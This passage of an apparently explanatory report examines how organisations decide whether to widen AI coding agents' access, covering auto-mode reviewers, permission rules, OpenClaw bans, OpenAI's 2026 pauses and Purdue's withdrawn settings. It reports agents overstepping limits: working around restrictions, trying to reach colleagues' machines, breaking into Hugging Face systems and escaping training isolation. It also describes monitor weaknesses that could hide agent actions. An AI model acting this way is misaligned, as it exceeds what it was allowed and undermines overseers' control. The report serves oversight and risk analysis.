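It also assumes one harmful proposal per run. After a refusal, Claude Code lets the agent try another approach, and returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If an agent made three harmful proposals and the reviewer judged each one independently, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. In practice the agent may well choose something safer. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. But unlimited retries would give a determined or hijacked agent many chances to get a harmful proposal approved.

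For these reasons, a reviewer works better inside a sandbox than as a replacement for one. Anthropic itself made this argument in May 2026, writing that any probabilistic defence will miss something and that most of its engineering effort had gone into containment.

### When users widen access themselves

A strict default no longer protects users who loosen it, and many do. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is close to allowing everything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

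Trębacz and colleagues describe the same behaviour among OpenAI's staff. Some switched to Full Access, and a sizeable minority allowed every command that began with "python". Auto mode ignores rules that would let the agent run any code, so those commands still go to its reviewer. But OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that in Codex a broad rule can remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to guard.

This is the best argument for relaxing a default, because an imperfect reviewer that people leave on may prevent more harm than prompts they switch off. It doesn't apply to developers who read each command. Anthropic admits that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

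Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode. If they preferred manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would have contained more harm even if review was equally good in both modes. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded them.

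### What to establish before access grows

User behaviour can show that a restriction is failing without showing that the agent is ready for more access. To judge readiness, OpenAI's August 2026 guide for security managers recommends an "expansion gate", a set of conditions to meet before an agent's reach increases. Under the gate, the organisation should document how the agent could credibly fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. The organisation should also confirm that somebody has approved the added authority and that monitoring and recovery still work with the change.

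Suppose the team with the refund bug has only let the agent edit files so far, and now wants it to submit fixes to the shared repository by itself. The team might prepare the following.

| Condition | What the team could show |
|---|---|
| Credible failures and abuses | The agent might submit a fix that breaks the checkout page, or a planted bug report might make it include private data |
| Influences on the agent | It reads bug reports from the public and the documentation of outside libraries |
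| Actions that still need approval | Merging a fix, and changing the review rules |
| Evidence that the limits work | The repository rejects an attempt to merge with the agent's token |
| Monitoring and recovery | A developer can trace each submission, cancel the token and restore the earlier code |

OpenAI also advises that, before giving an agent broad autonomy, teams rehearse how they would respond to a compromised tool and to an attempted transfer of sensitive data. A rehearsal might reveal, for example, that nobody can cancel the token while one person is on holiday.

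The guide doesn't specify how many clean runs a team needs or how many attacks a reviewer may miss, so two teams could follow it and reach opposite decisions. That flexibility is reasonable when one agent edits a website and another handles payments, but it also lets an impatient team fill in the documents and approve what it had already decided to do. A team can guard against this by choosing its own thresholds before seeing the results.

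Customers have more published evidence for applying such a gate to some product changes than to others. Anthropic published the most evidence before changing its default, including outside tests and the reviewer's failures. OpenAI published miss rates and known weaknesses for Auto-review soon after releasing it. OpenAI described the controls for internet access in Codex in June 2025 and for cloud sign-in in August 2026, but gave no comparable measurements.

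Both companies justify their reviewers mainly as a way to reduce interruptions and lost productivity. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at Team and Enterprise customers submit about 25 per cent more code changes, although more active developers may be more likely to adopt it. Neither company cites competition as a reason, but Anthropic's announcement compares its results with OpenAI's, and the two released similar features within months of each other. Competition could explain this, but so could both companies hearing the same complaint from their users.

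User demand matters because access that nobody needs isn't worth any risk. But demand can't establish that a limit is safe to remove, since users would ask for fewer permission prompts whether the agent failed once in a thousand runs or once in a million. Anthropic judged auto mode by whether it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That standard is sensible for choosing between two defaults, but it is a low one for deciding whether an agent should be able to change a live database at all, because the average tester in Anthropic's study approved the dangerous command.

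OpenAI's guide recommends granting access for a limited time rather than permanently, and reassessing the task after an agent crosses a boundary with approval. If the refund agent's permission to submit fixes expired after two weeks, the team would have to review how the agent had used it before renewing it.

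## Where restrictions are kept, restored or abandoned

Some organisations give agents no access at all. Others have granted access and then revoked it. One university computing centre dropped its rules because it could not enforce them.

### Company bans on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own machines. It can run commands and, according to Financial News (2026), read information on the computer and control the mouse and keyboard. An employee who installs it on a work laptop may therefore give it shell access, signed-in accounts and control of the laptop's settings all at once, without the employer's security staff knowing.

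In February 2026 three South Korean internet companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun (Karrot Market in English), restricted OpenClaw. Kakao told Financial News that its notice covered the internal network and work devices and was meant to protect the company's information assets. Danggeun also blocked Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents, according to Bizhankook. Bizhankook attributes the bans to a judgement that existing security systems could not adequately control an agent with access to internal systems. That reason would hold even if OpenClaw rarely made a mistake, because it concerns the companies' own defences.

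*Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, goes further and attributes cases of data exposure to the agent. But its summary is AI-generated and doesn't identify any of the cases, so it adds little to what the companies said.

Accounts of Meta's restriction differ in scope. Another AI-generated summary, the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), lists Meta among the companies that banned the agent. Hills (2026), in *Meta and Other Tech Firms Restrict OpenClaw Use Amid Mounting Security Fears*, describes a narrower restriction, based on an interview in WIRED. A Meta executive, speaking anonymously, said he had told his team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. He feared a privacy breach in an otherwise secure environment. Hills's account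 is more believable because it comes from someone who gave the order. The order, as he described it, also doesn't rule out trying the agent on a separate machine.

Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks* reports that China's industry ministry at first urged users to check whether their OpenClaw installations were exposed and to use strong authentication, without banning the software. According to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works*, the ministry then barred OpenClaw from banks, state-owned enterprises and government agencies, while Shenzhen, Wuxi and Hefei offered businesses up to 5 million yuan to build on it. Adversa AI is a security company with an interest in the subject, and its account is the only evidence here for this ban. The company interprets the two policies as a sign that the government is conflicted, but they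 could be consistent, since a bank usually has far more to lose from one bad action than a start-up does.

A ban on a named product is easy to announce because nobody has to work out which permissions each task needs. But it withholds shell access, credentials and system changes from only one program. An employee could install a different agent with the same abilities, and OpenClaw had already been called Clawdbot and Moltbot. A rule that no unapproved agent may run commands on a work device would cover OpenClaw's successors too. The six cybersecurity agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks likewise applies to any agent.

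### OpenAI's three pauses

OpenAI restricted its own models three times in 2026. It described the first two pauses in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, a news agency report that quotes the company, gives the terms of the third.

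| When | What OpenAI stopped | What it later allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Employees' use of a model built for very long tasks | Limited use, with a monitor following each session |
| From July | Research runs in which its frontier (most advanced) models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Code execution by a more restricted route, then other work case by case |
| September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Training and internal use, but no live internet access during training |

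These pauses mostly affected models that customers could not yet use. But they matter to deployers because OpenAI withheld some of the same powers from agents it knew better than any customer could.

#### Limited access under a monitor

The first pause came after the model, during limited internal use, worked around restrictions on what it could reach and where it could send its results. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was not enough, because a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

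The new monitor therefore follows the whole session. If it finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained this model to remember them better. That finding is another reason not to rely on an instruction such as "wait until I review" during a long task.

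Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives no counts, and its examples make the severity rating look generous. In one, the model tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines, but failed. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. These misses did little damage partly because the attempts failed.

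OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. That is encouraging, but several weeks of limited use aren't enough to show that the failure rate is very low.

#### Code execution before internet access

In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped frontier models in its research clusters from executing code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, but reviewed the remaining work one job at a time. In 2025, OpenAI had also given its Codex agent a shell before giving it internet access.

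For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra, a forthcoming model, were still on hold.

OpenAI's new monitoring for research has a stricter default than its monitor for employees' sessions. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This follows the logic of fail-safe defaults, because staff are meant to stop the activity when they are unsure. Thirty minutes may be quick enough to catch an agent that spends hours trying to escape its sandbox, but it is far too slow to prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

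#### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in training reached the public internet, although OpenAI had tried to isolate it. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for others. It said it would not resume training the model involved.

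Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI separately disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching US government websites. That disclosure may have added pressure, but OpenAI gave the 20 September incident as the reason in its own report.

OpenAI had argued that the training was safe because the model couldn't reach the live internet and monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident showed that the model could reach it. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document such arguments and their evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its eventual goal was documentation as rigorous as that in aviation or nuclear power.

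OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* uses OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which is consistent with counting from 20 September. The company announced the wider pause around 25 September, about six days before training resumed.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. Its frontier models now train with an offline collection of web pages, and it plans to keep them off the live internet until better safeguards justify wider access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those better safeguards would be. Without a stated threshold, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether OpenAI eventually lifts the restriction because of evidence or impatience.

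The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

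The restriction was still in place on 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). By then OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model used tools. It also required a safety review before a model moved from research to employees, and another before it reached customers. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

### Purdue's withdrawn settings

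Purdue University's research computing centre, RCAC, runs clusters of linked computers that many researchers share. It used to publish a settings and permission file for each of five agent harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, and described the files as enforced on its clusters. RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)* explains that the centre stopped after concluding, from review and testing, that a system-wide file did not reliably control harnesses that researchers install and configure themselves.

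RCAC now leaves permissions to each user. It tells users to set up their harness so that destructive or irreversible commands need approval, and it lists commands worth allowing and operations worth blocking. It still supplies files that describe each cluster to an agent. These may help an agent avoid mistakes, but they don't block any actions.

Withdrawing the policy was better than continuing to describe it as enforced, because researchers who wrongly believed that RCAC had blocked dangerous commands might have left agents unattended. But RCAC has moved the decision to people who may loosen their settings for convenience, as many Claude Code users have done. It has not published incident counts from before or after the change.

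The centre's problem came from where it placed the rules. A company that manages its employees' laptops can choose the harness and deliver settings that users can't override. On a cluster where people bring their own harnesses, a dependable limit has to be enforced below the harness. For example, the operating system could give each agent a separate account that can write to one project folder but not to the researcher's other files. This limit would apply to any harness the researcher installed, but it would require more work from the centre, and researchers would have to run their agents under the restricted account.

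### The cost of keeping a block

OpenAI gives the clearest evidence that restrictions are expensive. In August it wrote that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays", though it put no figure on the delays. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output, but said the share varies a lot between jobs.

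Such figures are of little use for judging an ordinary company. Kakao, for example, doesn't train frontier models with OpenAI's methods, and a ban on one agent needs no elaborate monitoring. The ban's main drawback is that employees finish some work more slowly than they would with the agent, and nobody appears to have measured that delay at any of the companies that banned OpenClaw.

#### Unsanctioned use

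A common argument against bans is that employees will use the agent anyway, where the company can't see it. TechInformed reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 82 per cent of enterprises had found AI agents they did not know about in their systems, and 65 per cent reported an incident involving an agent in the previous 12 months.

The survey shows that many organisations don't know which agents they have, but it doesn't show that bans are the cause. Software suppliers have been adding agents to products that companies already use, so an unknown agent may have arrived in an update. TechInformed also cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that up to 40 per cent of business applications would include agents for particular tasks by the end of 2026, compared with less than 5 per cent in 2025. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, may benefit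 from the finding.

Evidence about OpenClaw is weaker. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* says that use kept growing despite the warnings, but gives no figures. Any growth might have come from people using it at home, where no employer's ban applied. A useful study would compare companies that banned agents with similar companies that offered an approved one, counting the unapproved agents on work devices before and after each policy began.

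The argument is still plausible, since people do get around controls that obstruct their work. It is strongest against a ban that offers no alternative. Adversa AI calls for a security strategy instead of a ban, but a company can have both. It could keep OpenClaw off ordinary laptops and let employees use an approved agent on an isolated machine with dedicated credentials. Employees would then have less reason to hide their use of agents.

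#### Exceptions

A block also takes work to maintain if people keep needing exceptions. This work can last for weeks, as it did in OpenAI's case-by-case review after the Hugging Face incident. There seems to be no survey of how many exceptions organisations grant or how long they spend on them.

Exceptions can weaken the block as well. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes how OpenAI reduced the connections out of its training systems after July but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. When the company later had its own agents attack these systems, they found weaknesses in almost every remaining service, which gave them limited forms of internet access. Together, these connections left the models much less isolated than OpenAI had intended.

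OpenAI also reported that its agents found no route they could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors. That result favours combining a block with monitoring, although OpenAI was testing its own defences. Exceptions to a block are part of the agent's access, so if a team blocks the internet for its coding agent but lets it reach a logging service, the team should test whether the agent can reach anything else through that service.

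### Whether better models justify wider access

Restrictions may still be needed as models improve, because more capable models are usually given larger jobs. A new model might make half as many mistakes as the old one, but OpenAI warned in July that the failures its tests miss may have greater consequences as tasks become longer and more complex.

The expected-loss rule shows how both points can be true. Suppose the old agent caused harm in 1 run in 100,000, and each harmful run cost $50,000. The new one causes harm half as often, but the team now lets it handle whole database migrations, where a harmful run costs $500,000.

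| | Old model, old access | New model, wider access |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm per run | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Cost of a harmful run | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss per run | $0.50 | $2.50 |

The better model has five times the expected harm. The wider access could still be worthwhile, because a migration may save much more than a small bug fix. The team should allow the migration if it saves $5 per run, but not if it saves $1. These figures are invented and show only that a lower error rate doesn't settle whether to widen access.

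If the team gives the new model the same access as the old one, the most damage it can do stays the same, so fewer mistakes should mean less harm. But this holds only if the new model can't get past the limits. OpenAI found that earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, while its long-task model often kept trying and sometimes got past it. A sandbox may have a perfect record because no earlier model was persistent enough to find the hole in it, so a more capable model can do more damage with the same permissions.

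There is disagreement about how far monitoring can make up for this. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator thezvi praised OpenAI for taking the long-task model offline but rejected monitoring as a lasting answer for models that try to evade their restrictions. He argued that models will get better at escaping as they improve. He accepts learning from incidents if it leads developers to the underlying cause, but thinks fixing one symptom after another leaves the danger in place.

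OpenAI would reply that its fixes do carry over. It reported that when a model did better on tests based on real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use, but it published no numbers. The September incident somewhat supports the doubters. According to IANS, OpenAI's training already penalised the behaviour correctly, yet the agent still did it. One incident can't show how often the training fails, but it is a good reason to keep a network block even after a model has learned not to bypass it.

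The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August Anthropic, by contrast, considered a pause unnecessary for its own models as long as its safeguards held, and cited a 186-page risk report. By late September, the heads of both companies had called for slower development, according to Condon. Anthropic's August argument depended on its safeguards, so it doesn't support giving a model more access just because the model is more capable.

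Much of the disagreement comes from using "better" to mean both more able to finish difficult tasks and more likely to stay within what the user authorised. Only the latter is a reason to trust a model with more access, and greater ability can increase the harm when a model exceeds its authorisation. OpenAI's November policy reflects this distinction by relying most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, and by requiring a review of the model and its safeguards before access grows.

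Before upgrading its agent, the team fixing the refund bug would need to check whether the new model makes fewer mistakes, perhaps by repeating earlier tasks with it. The team would also need to test whether the existing limits still hold. For example, a block that depends on the agent's own token is less effective if the new model is better at finding a different token.
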